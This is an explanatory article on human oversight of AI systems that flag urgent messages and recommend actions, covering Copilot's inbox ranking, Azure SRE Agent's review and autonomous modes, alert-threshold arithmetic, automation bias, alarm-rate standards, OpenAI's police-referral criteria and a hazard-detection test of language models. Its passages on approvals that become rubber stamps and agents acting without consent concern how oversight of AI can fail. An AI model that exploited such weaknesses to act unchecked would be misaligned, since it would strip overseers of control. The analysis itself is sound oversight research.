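# Human oversight and escalation in AI systems that make urgent recommendations at work

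## What is a priority mode, and where does a person come into it?

A priority mode is the part of an AI assistant that marks some messages or events as urgent, interrupts a person about them and recommends an action. Office workers encounter it in their email, and engineers who keep online services running encounter it in the software that wakes them at night. Hospitals, emergency dispatchers and pilots have used similar systems for much longer, which is why much of the research comes from those fields. An alert is the notice the person receives. Escalation means passing a matter to a person, or from one person to another with more authority or time. Human oversight here means checking what the system flags and recommends, and stopping it when it is wrong.

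Sorting mail by machine is an old idea. In Practical 365's *Prioritize My Inbox Advances the State of the Email Filtering Art* (2025), Tony Redmond recalls research at Digital Equipment Corporation nearly forty years ago that led to a program that applied rules set by each mailbox's owner. Newer systems use large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can classify a message without a separate rule for every case.

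For example, a factory's maintenance inbox might receive 1,000 messages a day, of which 20 are truly urgent. The rest are delivery notes, shift reports, automatic readings and requests for new light fittings. One message reports that pump 3 is overheating, and the assistant recommends shutting it down. A technician is on duty but busy with other work.

### Five steps from message to action

Five steps separate the arrival of that message from a stopped pump: the system detects the message, ranks it, notifies a person, recommends an action and, in some products, acts. Two Microsoft products show how much a person can do at each step. "Prioritize my inbox" is a feature of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in the Outlook email program. Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent helps engineers who run services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and it can both report on a server and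 restart it.

**Detect.** According to Microsoft's *Prioritize my inbox*, Copilot reviews email as it arrives, without delaying delivery. It does not evaluate mail that a rule has sent to a subfolder, mail that the sender marked as low importance, encrypted messages that it cannot read, or mail "with very little content". Microsoft gives no minimum length, so Copilot might never rank a three-word message about a hot pump. If the factory's team works from a common inbox, it could not use the feature there, because Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Copilot in Outlook* limits the assistant to a user's primary mailbox and excludes shared and group mailboxes.

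With the SRE Agent, detection starts in a separate monitoring service, and an engineer decides which of that service's alerts the agent picks up. In Microsoft's setup guide, *Step 4*, the engineer writes a response plan that filters alerts by severity and by words in the title. Before saving the plan, she can preview the alerts from, say, the last seven days that would have matched, and check that they include one she knows should be there.

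Copilot ranks each email as high, normal or low priority based on factors such as the people on the thread, their job titles and the content, and it tends to rank mail that requires action higher. The user has to write at least one instruction for what counts as high priority. Microsoft's examples include "It's from my manager"; the technician might write "It's about equipment that is overheating". Changing an instruction affects only mail that arrives afterwards.

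Practical 365 points out that these instructions are the user's only control. Microsoft does not publish the built-in rules that work alongside them. Matthew Marzynski, a product manager at Microsoft, says in the company's account of the feature that it also learns from how a person works. That may well improve the ranking, but it also means the result depends on more than the written instructions. The technician can describe what matters to him, but he cannot set the threshold (the estimated probability or expected cost above which the system alerts, escalates or acts).

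The SRE Agent takes its severity levels from the monitoring service. By default, according to Microsoft's *Incident response plans*, it adds an alert that fires again within three hours to the existing investigation. Engineers can change that window or turn this grouping off. Microsoft suggests turning it off for critical alerts that need a new investigation each time they fire.

**Notify.** In Outlook, Copilot marks a high-priority message with an up arrow in the message list and replaces its first line with a short summary. When the user opens the message, an explanation of why it may matter appears. This is a mild interruption, and a technician who is not looking at the list will not see the arrow. He can sort the inbox by priority, which keeps every message in view. If he filters it to show only high-priority mail, he also hides any urgent messages that Copilot failed to mark. According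 to Microsoft's *Grouped notifications in Outlook* (2026), ordinary notifications are also changing, so that emails arriving within seconds of each other produce a single alert unless the user changes the setting.

The SRE Agent changes what the person looks at. It acknowledges an incident within seconds, gathers logs and deployment records, and prepares a finding. Microsoft's *Automate Incident Response* advertises the result as "reviewing conclusions, not raw metrics". This saves real effort for an engineer who would otherwise open five tabs at 3 a.m., but it also puts her one step further from the evidence. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) makes the more general point that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it.

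Outlook's priority feature barely reaches the **recommend** step, since it explains why a message matters but leaves the response to the reader. *Microsoft adds agentic Copilot tools to Outlook inbox* (Mitchell, 2026) describes additions that go further by triaging mail and rescheduling conflicting meetings.

Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* gives a fuller recommendation in an invented incident. At 3:47 a.m. an alert fires for high memory use on a production service. The agent finds memory at 94% and climbing since 1:30, sees no recent deployment, and retrieves a record of a similar incident in January that a restart resolved. It then proposes a restart and lists this evidence above Approve and Deny buttons. The engineer can read the evidence and refuse, but the proposal includes no other explanation for the rising memory and no alternative to restarting, so an engineer who wants either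 must find it.

Outlook's Copilot can archive, delete or move mail when a user tells it to. According to Microsoft's guide to the function, it shows a confirmation card only when the command affects more than five emails, so a misunderstood command can delete up to five emails without confirmation.

Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes two main settings for how the SRE Agent acts. In Review mode, the agent waits for approval. This is a form of consent, where the system acts only after a person approves, rather than a veto, where it acts unless a person stops it in time. In Autonomous mode, the agent acts and reports afterwards. Review mode holds back changes to Azure infrastructure, but the agent sends emails and Teams messages without an Approve button unless someone adds further controls. In both modes, the agent cannot run delete commands or change a resource that an administrator has locked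 as read-only, and it logs every action with its trigger and result.

Microsoft's guidance on when to use each mode is inconsistent. The *Run Modes* guide on the agent's own site recommends Review for production incidents, while *Incident response plans* advises Autonomous for P1 outages, the most severe class, and Review for less severe alerts. Both recommendations have a rationale, since a wrong action does the most harm in a production system and waiting does the most harm in a severe outage. The documents also disagree about the default for incident response plans. *Run Modes* gives it as Autonomous, while *Run modes*, a guide of the same name on Microsoft's Learn site, gives it as Review.

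Microsoft also suggests starting in Review, watching the proposals for two to four weeks, and switching to Autonomous wherever "you're always approving". However, an unbroken run of approvals is weak evidence that the agent is always right, because an engineer who had stopped reading the proposals could also approve them all.

### Right and wrong alerts

Any alerting system has four possible outcomes. It can alert on an urgent message (a correct alert) or on one that is not urgent (a false alarm), and it can stay silent about an urgent message (a miss) or about an ordinary one (a correct silence). Suppose the factory's assistant gets nine in ten right on both kinds of message. A day in the maintenance inbox then looks like this:

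| | Truly urgent (20) | Not urgent (980) |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant alerts | 18 correct alerts | 98 false alarms |
| Assistant stays silent | 2 misses | 882 correct silences |

Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent cases that the system marks as urgent, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-urgent cases that it leaves unmarked, here 882 of 980, also 90%. Precision, which medical papers call positive predictive value, is the share of alerts that are truly urgent, here 18 of 116, or about 16%. The technician therefore gets more than five false alarms for every real one, even though sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

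The cause is the base rate, the share of all messages that are truly urgent, which in this inbox is 2%. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, a paper on the scores that hospitals use to spot deteriorating patients, gives the relation:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The paper plots this for two very good scores. Both have 99% sensitivity, but one has 99% specificity and the other has 96%. At a base rate of 2%, the formula gives a precision of about 67% for the first and 34% for the second. The three-point drop in specificity halves the precision because it affects the 980 ordinary messages in every 1,000, which far outnumber the 20 urgent ones.

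A precision figure from one workplace is therefore a poor guide to precision in another. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* shows the same effect for a medical test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The test's precision is 82% where half the people tested have the condition and 19% where one in twenty does. Sensitivity and specificity vary less between settings. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats them as stable for practical purposes but notes that they can shift somewhat with the population. Such shifts probably matter more for an inbox than for a blood test, since a new supplier or a new reporting form can change how urgent messages look. Plain accuracy, the share of all messages that the system classifies correctly, is of little use here because an assistant that never sent an alert would still classify 980 of every 1,000 messages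 correctly.

None of these measures covers the recommendation. An alert that Pump 3 is overheating may be correct, but shutting the pump down may still be the wrong move, for example because it supplies cooling water to a furnace. The technician therefore has to judge the alert and the recommendation separately, and a good record on alerts does not show that the recommendations are sound.

The technician's response to a wrong output matters as much as how often the system produces one. Over-reliance means accepting the system's output when it is wrong. It often results from automation bias, the tendency to let a system's output replace one's own checking, which leads to two kinds of error. If a faulty sensor prompted the message and the technician stops a healthy pump because the assistant told him to, he makes a commission error. If the assistant leaves a message about a leaking valve unmarked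 and he misses the leak for that reason, he makes an omission error. A false alarm or a miss is the system's error and becomes a human error only when nobody catches it.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical studies, found that automation bias leads to errors of both omission and commission when decision aids are imperfect. It also found that people became complacent, paying less attention to what the automation was doing, when several tasks competed for their attention. This happened to experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not prevent it. The technician with other work to do is in much the same position, but whether a shortage of time makes him more likely to follow wrong advice is a separate question for experiments.

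### Why urgency strains oversight

Checking an urgent recommendation takes time, and the delay can cause damage. Suppose the technician needs ten minutes to walk to pump 3 and look, the recommendation to shut it down has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a needless shutdown costs $30,000 in lost production. If his check always finds the mistake, it saves 0.1 × $30,000, or $3,000 on average. But there is a 90% chance that the pump really is overheating and will be damaged while he walks. If the damage costs $200 a minute, the expected loss is 0.9 × 10 × $200, or $1,800, so he should go and look. At $400 a minute, the expected loss is $3,600, so on average he does better to shut the pump down without checking.

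The figures are invented, but in general, the faster the harm grows, the less checking a person can justify, even when the chance of a mistake stays the same. The technician does not know the real figures. The urgent mark on his screen is in effect an estimate of one of them, made by the system he is supposed to check.

Vendors argue for more automation by pointing to the harm that delay causes. Sabyasachi-Samaddar (2026), writing on Microsoft's community site about the SRE Agent, says that in a traditional response people take 5 to 15 minutes to acknowledge an alert and 15 to 30 minutes to investigate it. The post is promotional, and these times are illustrative rather than measured. The argument is sound in that a service that is down stays down while someone logs in, but it leaves out the harm a quick wrong action can do.

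A person needs more than time in order to disagree. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) aims to derive general conditions for effective oversight, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists the four requirements: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. For the technician, causal power means that he can keep the pump running or stop it. Epistemic access means that he knows enough about the pump, the assistant and the consequences of each choice. Self-control means that he is in a state to act on his own judgement, and fitting intentions mean that he is trying to prevent harm rather than just clear the queue.

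Urgency does the most harm to epistemic access. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as detecting cues that something is wrong, and lists poorly designed interfaces and too little presentation time among the obstacles. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) relays reports of an extreme case from warfare, in which officers took as little as twenty seconds to approve the outputs of AI-assisted targeting systems, mainly confirming a demographic characteristic without examining how the system had classified the target. The account is second-hand and the setting is very different from a factory, but it shows how little a required approval can involve.

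*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* cites cases in which operators did catch the mistakes of automated systems, but describes the research overall as mixed. The person remains formally responsible whether or not the conditions for catching errors hold. Microsoft tells users in *Get started with Cowork*, a guide to another of its office agents, that they are responsible for the actions Copilot takes on their behalf.

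A person may have the time and information to decide but lack the authority. In the SRE Agent's Review mode, only administrators can approve a proposal. When the agent lacks permission for a command and asks to borrow a person's credentials, a standard user can see the request but cannot use its buttons. If he is the one awake at 3:47 a.m., he has to find an administrator before the agent can proceed, and memory use keeps rising in the meantime.

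## How is the threshold for an urgent alert set?

An assistant that estimates a 10% chance that a pump is overheating still needs a rule for what to do next. It could interrupt the technician, call in a second person such as his supervisor, or stop the pump before anyone approves. Each step needs its own threshold because a mistake does a different amount of harm at each one. A needless interruption wastes a few minutes of the technician's time, a needless call also wastes the supervisor's, and a needless shutdown costs the factory $30,000 in the example above.

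### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

The simplest rule needs two costs. Call the cost of a false alarm C_F, the cost of a miss C_M, and the probability that the message is urgent p. An alert wastes effort only if the message is not urgent, so alerting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_F. Silence does harm only if the message is urgent, so it has an expected cost of p × C_M. Alerting is cheaper when p × C_M is larger than (1 − p) × C_F, which rearranges to:

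p > C_F ÷ (C_F + C_M)

Suppose a needless interruption costs $5 and a missed urgent message costs $200 on average. The threshold is then 5 ÷ 205, or about 2.4%. That looks low, since 40 of every 41 alerts sent right at the threshold would be false. But 40 needless interruptions cost $200, which is no more than the one miss they prevent. (A correct alert interrupts the technician too, so C_M should be the extra loss from a miss compared with a correct alert. If a miss loses $205 and dealing with the alert would have cost $5 anyway, C_M is $200.)

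The rule also lets us work out from an existing threshold how bad a miss is assumed to be compared with a false alarm. Alerting only above 50% implies that the two are equally bad, whether or not anyone intended that. A threshold of 20% implies that a miss is four times as bad.

The same formula gives the other two thresholds. If calling the supervisor for nothing costs $50, and leaving her out of a real emergency costs an extra $200, the system should call her when the chance of an emergency is above 20%. The threshold for stopping the pump without approval depends on how soon a person could check it. In the earlier example, an overheating pump suffers $200 of damage a minute. If nobody can reach it for an hour, waiting costs $12,000 if it really is overheating, and the threshold is 30,000 ÷ 42,000, or 71%. If the technician can check within ten minutes, waiting costs only $2,000 and the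 threshold rises to 94%. With the same ten-minute wait but damage of $400 a minute, the threshold is 88%. This is why a 90% chance of overheating justified a walk to the pump when the damage was $200 a minute, but an immediate shutdown when it was $400.

The case for letting the system act alone gets stronger as people get harder to reach. When a factory cuts its night shift, for example, the threshold for the system to act alone falls, even though the system has become no more accurate.

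### What a delay costs

The simple rule treats every miss as equally bad. In practice, the technician will probably read the message eventually, and most of the harm comes from the delay. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, built a model of email alerts around that delay. In its general form, the loss from waiting is the expected value of the best action now minus that of the best action still available later. For email, they simplified this to a quantity a computer could calculate for each message.

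The system uses a set of message classes, each with a fixed loss for every hour a message goes unread. Since the system cannot be sure which class a message belongs to, it multiplies each class's hourly loss by the probability that the message belongs to that class, then adds the results. Horvitz and his co-authors call this total the message's expected criticality. A message with a 10% chance of losing $60 an hour and a 90% chance of losing $1 an hour has an expected criticality of 0.1 × $60 + 0.9 × $1, or $6.90 an hour.

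The value of an alert depends on how long the message would otherwise wait. If the technician would next look at his inbox in two hours, an alert now saves 2 × $6.90, or $13.80. If he would look in half an hour, the alert saves $3.45. The full model averages over the possible waiting times, because the system can only estimate when he will look.

The model weighs this against the cost of interrupting him, which depends on what he is doing. The system also has to estimate that, from his calendar, his keyboard and mouse use, and the sound in his office. An alert might cost $6 if he is concentrating on a repair and $1 if he is catching up on paperwork. If the probabilities are 80% and 20%, the expected cost of interrupting him is $5.

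The net value of the alert is its value minus this cost, and the system should alert the technician when the result is positive. With a two-hour wait, the net value is $8.80, so the system should alert him. With a half-hour wait, it is −$1.55, so the system should not. The break-even wait is about 43 minutes. A fixed label of high, normal or low priority, such as Outlook's Copilot gives, cannot account for the wait, so it cannot show that the same message is worth an alert when the technician is away from his inbox but not when he is about to open it.

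The model also covers alerts that combine several messages. Three messages worth $3.45 each would not justify three separate interruptions at $5 each, but together they are worth $10.35, enough to justify one combined alert that costs $7. Horvitz and colleagues warn that adding the values can overstate the total when the messages are related. For example, three emails about the same hot pump are worth little more than one.

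The weakest part of the simplification is the assumption that loss accrues at a fixed hourly rate. A pump may run hot for twenty minutes with little damage and then seize, and a permit that expires at five o'clock causes no loss until five. In such cases, the average loss per hour matters much less than whether the technician will look before the deadline. The paper describing the model acknowledges that losses can be nonlinear, and notes that delay usually does less harm once a meeting has passed, because most options for acting on the message are gone.

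Putting a price on an interruption is also difficult. Anderson, Hübener and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Attention Management Systems in Ubiquitous Computing Environments*, found broad agreement that interruptions make people slower and more error-prone at the task they were doing, although one laboratory study found this only when the interrupting task was complex enough. In an experiment they describe, people reported more stress and frustration when an interruption fell between closely related steps than when it came after they had finished a part of the task. This supports letting the cost vary with what the person is doing. It also suggests a simple improvement, waiting for a natural break. Holding the $6.90-an-hour message for ten minutes loses $1.15, so the wait is worth it if it brings the cost of interrupting the technician down from $6 to $1, but the same wait is not worth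 it for a message that loses $200 for each minute of delay.

Horvitz's team built parts of the model into PRIORITIES, software that ran with Outlook 2000. It estimated how critical each email was from the sender, the number of recipients, phrases such as "as soon as possible", verb tenses and any dates mentioned. The team trained a classifier on about 1,500 messages, split roughly evenly between high and low priority. In one check, an author of the paper scored 200 of the emails that arrived over three days from 1 to 100 for criticality. The system's estimates correlated with those scores at 0.9, which is high, but the scores came from one person who had helped to build the system. The widely distributed version sorted mail by criticality and could forward urgent messages to a phone or pager. Only a more advanced prototype used the full net-value calculation. The model is a good guide to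 what a threshold should take into account, but the paper offers little evidence that it helps people at work beyond the team's own positive impressions.

### How many alerts one person can handle

The rule sets a threshold for a single message, but the technician has to deal with the whole day's alerts. The table below uses the same maintenance inbox, with 20 urgent messages among 1,000. The first three rows show one system at three thresholds, and the last shows a better system. A false alarm still costs $5 and a miss costs $200.

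| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct alerts | False alarms | Precision | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 95% | 85% | 19 | 147 | 11% | $935 |
| Middle threshold | 90% | 95% | 18 | 49 | 27% | $645 |
| High threshold | 70% | 99% | 14 | 9.8 | 59% | $1,249 |
| Better system | 90% | 99% | 18 | 9.8 | 65% | $449 |

Precision alone is not enough to set the threshold. At the middle threshold, nearly three in four alerts are false. Moving to the high threshold more than doubles precision, but the system then misses six urgent messages a day instead of two, and the total cost almost doubles. If a false alarm cost $25, the high threshold would be cheaper than the middle one.

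In the last row, a better classifier removes four-fifths of the false alarms without missing anything more. OpenAI claims this kind of improvement for a tool that helps human reviewers find images of child sexual abuse. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026), in early testing the tool flagged 48% fewer images while detecting the same number of abusive ones. Each flag would therefore be about 1.9 times as likely to be right.

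The table is based on the assumption that the fiftieth false alarm of the day does no more harm than the first. That is doubtful, because people respond less to alerts after many have been false or unimportant, which is called alert fatigue, and because their attention is limited. If each alert takes three minutes to assess, the 67 alerts at the middle threshold take 201 minutes, or about 40% of an eight-hour shift.

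Chemical plants and refineries have dealt with this problem for decades, and their industry bodies publish limits. The main documents are EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, and two standards, the American ISA-18.2 and the international IEC 62682. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects their targets:

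- In steady running, an operator should get about one alarm every ten minutes. About two is sub-optimal, and more than two is poor.
- No ten-minute period should bring more than ten alarms. Above that rate the operator faces an alarm flood, which should take up less than 1% of the time.
- About 80% of alarms should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high.

The first target is based on a simple estimate that an operator needs about ten minutes on average to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the process recover. One alarm every ten minutes therefore occupies an operator fully, so the target of about six an hour is a maximum for a technician with other work to do. If all the maintenance inbox's messages arrive in one eight-hour shift, the middle threshold produces more than eight alerts an hour and the low threshold about 21, both above the target.

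These targets have less research behind them than their precise numbers suggest. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering says that they draw largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees, and calls them a reasonable starting point. The same article says an operator can manage at most 12 alarms an hour over the long term. IChemE Safety Centre warns that the benchmarks are for process industries with central control rooms and that others will have to adjust them. Its table also relies on the third edition of EEMUA 191, although a fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems*, came out in 2024. The figures were not developed for office messages, but the reasoning about minutes per alert still applies well enough.

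Standards limit the share of high-priority alarms because a high-priority mark is useful only while it is rare. The IChemE guidance treats too many high-priority alarms as a sign that either the plant is grossly unsafe or someone has assigned the priorities wrongly. Wrong assignment seems to happen easily. In a dissertation on one company's alarm records, Hills found that high-priority alarms averaged five to six times the standards' percentage limit. If the limit was 5%, more than a quarter of the alarms were marked high priority. Anyone who writes the instructions for an inbox assistant may also be tempted to have it mark too many messages as urgent, since nobody wants to be responsible for an urgent message being marked as ordinary.

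A team can always meet an alarm-rate target by raising the threshold and accepting more misses, and no one can tell from the rate alone that it has done so. In the table, moving from the middle threshold to the high one brings the inbox well within the limit but adds $604 a day in costs. Adding a second person to share the alerts might be cheaper. The process industry usually starts by finding and fixing the few alarms that most often repeat needlessly. In the maintenance inbox, that might mean fixing a faulty sensor that sends thirty of the day's false alarms.

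Averages also hide surges in alerts. According to the IChemE guidance, operators hardly need alarms while a plant is stable, but most alarm systems fail during an upset, when operators need them most. After a week with an acceptable average, a power cut could send forty messages to the maintenance inbox in ten minutes.

### Why the probabilities must be right

Everything so far assumes that the system is calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the messages it scores at 10% turn out to be urgent, about half of those it scores at 50%, and so on. A system can rank every urgent message above the rest and still be badly calibrated. For example, if it scores every urgent message at 90% and every other message at 60%, a threshold of 2.4% would trigger an alert for every message.

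Many classifiers do not produce probabilities. The type used in PRIORITIES gives a score for how strongly a message resembles one class or another. Horvitz's team converted these scores into probabilities using a method by their colleague John Platt, which fits a curve to examples whose class is known.

The result still depends on how common urgent messages are among those examples. A message with no distinguishing features has a 50% chance of being urgent in an even mix of high and low priority, but a 2% chance in the maintenance inbox. Correcting a score from an even mix to a 2% base rate means multiplying its odds (the chance that the message is urgent divided by the chance that it is not) by 2 ÷ 98. A score of 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1, becomes about 16%, and a score of 99% becomes about 67%.

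Without the correction, the net-value model produces bad recommendations. If a message is given a 50% chance of losing $60 an hour, its expected criticality is $30.50 an hour, and a $5 interruption pays off if the technician would otherwise take ten minutes to look. At the true probability of 2%, the expected criticality is $2.18 an hour, and the interruption pays off only if the technician would otherwise take well over two hours. The correlation of 0.9 that Horvitz's team reported might not reveal such an error, since two sets of numbers can rise and fall together while one is far too high.

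Low thresholds are also the hardest to check. If 100 messages each have a 2.4% chance of being urgent, a reviewer should expect to find two or three urgent ones, but has about a 9% chance of finding none. Telling whether the real figure is 2% or 4% would take many hundreds of messages, including ones that never triggered an alert. The worse a miss is compared with a false alarm, the lower the threshold is set and the more messages reviewers must read to check it.

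### Passing on the uncertain cases

When a message is doubtful, the system can often ask someone to take a quick look, perhaps a clerk who sorts messages for the technician. Suppose this review costs R and the reviewer is always right. Review is then better than silence when p is above R ÷ C_M, and better than an immediate alert when p is below 1 − R ÷ C_F. If a review costs $2, a false alert costs $5 and a missed urgent message costs $200, the system should ignore messages with p below 1%, alert the technician when p is above 60%, and send the clerk everything in between. If a review costs more than about $4.90, it is never the best option, and the system should choose between an alert and silence.

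This is a version of Chow's rejection rule, which lets a classifier decline to answer when no answer is likely enough to be right. It is easy to apply, but it requires calibrated probabilities and assumes a good reviewer. When a missed urgent message is expensive, even a small reviewer error rate can cancel the benefit of review. For a message with a 30% chance of being urgent, an immediate alert has an expected cost of 0.7 × $5, or $3.50, so a perfect review at $2 is better. But if the clerk overlooks one urgent message in twenty, the review also carries an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.05 × $200, or $3. That brings the total to $5, which is more than the expected cost of alerting the technician directly.

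A more ambitious approach, known as learning to defer, takes the reviewer's mistakes into account. The system uses past cases to learn where the reviewer tends to be right, and passes on those he is likely to judge better than it would. These are not always the cases that are difficult for the system. A three-word email about a hot pump may be just as unclear to the clerk reviewing it, but he may easily understand a message that the system cannot interpret because it uses a nickname for a machine. This approach requires records of the clerk's decisions, which may come from quieter days than the one on which the system defers to him.

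### Thresholds in words

Many organisations state their thresholds in words. OpenAI, for example, has published a rule for deciding when to report a ChatGPT user to the police. The setting differs from a factory or an office inbox, and the action falls on the person who wrote the messages, but the process also involves automated flags, human reviewers and a decision that may be urgent. One such decision and a later change to the criteria are publicly documented.

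OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how automated systems flag conversations and trained staff assess them in context. The staff can dismiss a case, escalate it or ban the user. A small number of cases go to a deeper investigation with structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The document doesn't give a probability for any of these steps.

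People review the flags because the base rate of planned attacks is so low that even an accurate detector would produce too many false alarms for any police force to use its list. Suppose one user in ten million is planning an attack, and a detector with 99% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity screens 100 million users. It would flag about ten planners and about 100,000 other people.

In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged an account whose user had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed it, and some urged managers to contact Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it. In February 2026, police identified the user as the suspect in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia,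 that killed eight people.

Two weeks later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. O'Leary wrote that, based on what the company could see in June 2025, it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. A spokeswoman had described the threshold differently to the Wall Street Journal, as "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". These differ because a person can pose a risk without having made a plan.

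The letter also disclosed that OpenAI had loosened its criteria "several months ago", so the change probably dates from the second half of 2025. Under the newer criteria, a user can pose an imminent risk without having discussed a target, a means or a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer the June 2025 account to the police, though that is easier to say after the account's owner has become the suspect in a mass shooting. OpenAI used the words "imminent" and "credible" both before and after the change, yet the same conversations now lead to the opposite decision. The threshold in practice must therefore depend on the criteria OpenAI uses to apply those words, which it has described only in outline.

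Verbal rules have advantages. Reviewers can apply them to cases that nobody foresaw, and they avoid false precision about events too rare for anyone to calibrate a probability. But they obscure the trade-off between needless alerts and missed attacks, which a numerical threshold would make explicit. If "credible" means more likely than not, the rule treats a needless police visit and a missed attack as equally bad, which few people would accept. If a missed attack is a thousand times worse, the threshold should be about 0.1%, and the police would make up to a thousand needless visits for each attack they prevented. Few people would accept that either. The word "imminent" adds a separate test of how soon the harm would come. In Horvitz's model, a large enough loss can make up for a low probability, whereas a rule that requires both credibility and imminence excludes an attack planned for next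 year, however likely it is.

OpenAI's referrals to law enforcement appear to have risen steeply. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which also relays the Wall Street Journal, puts the earlier level at about 15 to 30 a year. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports OpenAI's figure of more than 200 in three months, an annual pace more than 26 times the earlier level. A lower threshold would explain the rise, but so would more users or better detection. The earlier figure comes from unnamed sources, and Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no baseline and did not report how many referrals led to arrests or charges. The record is good enough to show how a threshold stated in words works and how its meaning can shift, but judging whether the newer threshold is better would require figures on how many referrals were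 groundless and how many people whom OpenAI flagged but did not report went on to do harm.

### Who sets the costs, and who bears them

Someone has to choose the values of C_F and C_M in the formula. PRIORITIES was designed for a person's own inbox, where the same user bears both the interruptions and the delays, so it makes sense to set the costs by that user's preferences. At work the costs usually fall on different people. False alarms wake the technician, while the factory's owners pay for a ruined pump and anyone standing near it may get hurt. A manager who counts a night call as $5, the cost of the overtime, gets a threshold of 2.4%, while a technician who values the lost sleep at $50 gets 20%.

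The dispute inside OpenAI was largely about these harms. At one meeting, according to Mint, staff went through about ten cases to decide on criteria. Investigators wanted to notify the authorities far more often, while the legal team argued for more privacy. The company also pointed to the distress that a young person and their family suffer when police arrive unannounced. Both sides had reasonable concerns, but none of the people who would suffer the harms attended the meeting. Rijo describes a Brazilian man who spent 54 days in custody after OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI. He is accused of discussing plans to kill his son, and his lawyer denies his guilt. The referral may have saved a child's life if he is guilty, but if he is innocent, he suffered nearly all of the harm it caused.

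Lawsuits may give OpenAI a reason to lower its threshold for alerting police. Families of the Tumbler Ridge victims have filed seven suits against the company. British Columbia has also sued, seeking payment for rebuilding the school and for mental-health services, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes* (2026). If such claims succeed, missed threats will cost the company more. It will then have a financial reason to report too many people, unless those who suffer needless police visits can also recover their losses.

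The supplier of an office assistant chooses the built-in threshold, which the technician cannot change, but is little affected directly by missed or unnecessary alerts. Process plants set their alarms more openly. Under the standards that the IChemE Safety Centre summarises, a company writes down its principles for alarms, and a team from several disciplines reviews each alarm and records the reason for it. The guidance recommends asking operators for their views during the review.

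## How well do current systems recognise urgent messages?

Moving a threshold trades misses for false alarms, but it cannot make a system better at telling urgent messages from ordinary ones. The evidence on how well systems tell them apart comes mostly from messages patients send to doctors, and the results vary widely. Language models have recognised more than nine in ten emergencies in messages doctors wrote for a test, but fewer than one in three hazards in messages from real patients.

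### A test on 2,000 real messages

The lower figure comes from Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*. They took 2,000 text messages sent to care teams in Virginia, Washington and Ohio between January 2023 and November 2025 by patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. They left out messages only about appointments, bills or prescription refills. Three physicians read each message separately, without seeing any AI output, and marked whether it described a hazard such as a psychiatric crisis, a heart problem or a complication of pregnancy. The three agreed closely, and 165 messages (8.2%) were classed as describing a hazard.

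The team then ran thirteen configurations on the same messages. Three were general language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro), each instructed to put patient safety first and lean towards escalation. Another three were the same models with eight similar, already labelled messages added to each prompt. The other seven were a set of hand-written keyword rules and various tools trained on several hundred labelled messages from the same service.

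| Configuration | Hazards caught (of 165) | False alarms (of 1,835) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier | 160 | 1,665 | 97.0% | 9.3% |
| Controller, set to maximise its reward | 154 | 1,674 | 93.3% | 8.8% |
| Action recommender | 70 | 363 | 42.4% | 80.2% |
| Sentence-meaning classifier | 70 | 507 | 42.4% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 53 | 252 | 32.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 237 | 29.7% | 87.1% |
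| GPT-5.5 with examples | 43 | 205 | 26.1% | 88.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with examples | 36 | 151 | 21.8% | 91.8% |
| Hazard-category classifier | 11 | 51 | 6.7% | 97.2% |
| Keyword rules | 10 | 32 | 6.1% | 98.3% |
| Same controller, threshold tuned for sensitivity | 4 | 6 | 2.4% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with examples | 4 | 37 | 2.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 10 | 1.8% | 99.5% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged hazards a little over twice as often as ordinary messages, so they could distinguish the two to some extent. But each missed more than 110 of the 165 hazards, and only about 17% of their alerts were correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged only three hazards, despite the same instruction to lean towards escalation. All three models answered yes or no without a probability, so nobody could make them more cautious by lowering the threshold for an alert.

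The tools in the top two rows have much higher sensitivity only because they flagged nine messages in ten. The word-frequency classifier flagged 97% of the hazards and 91% of the other messages.

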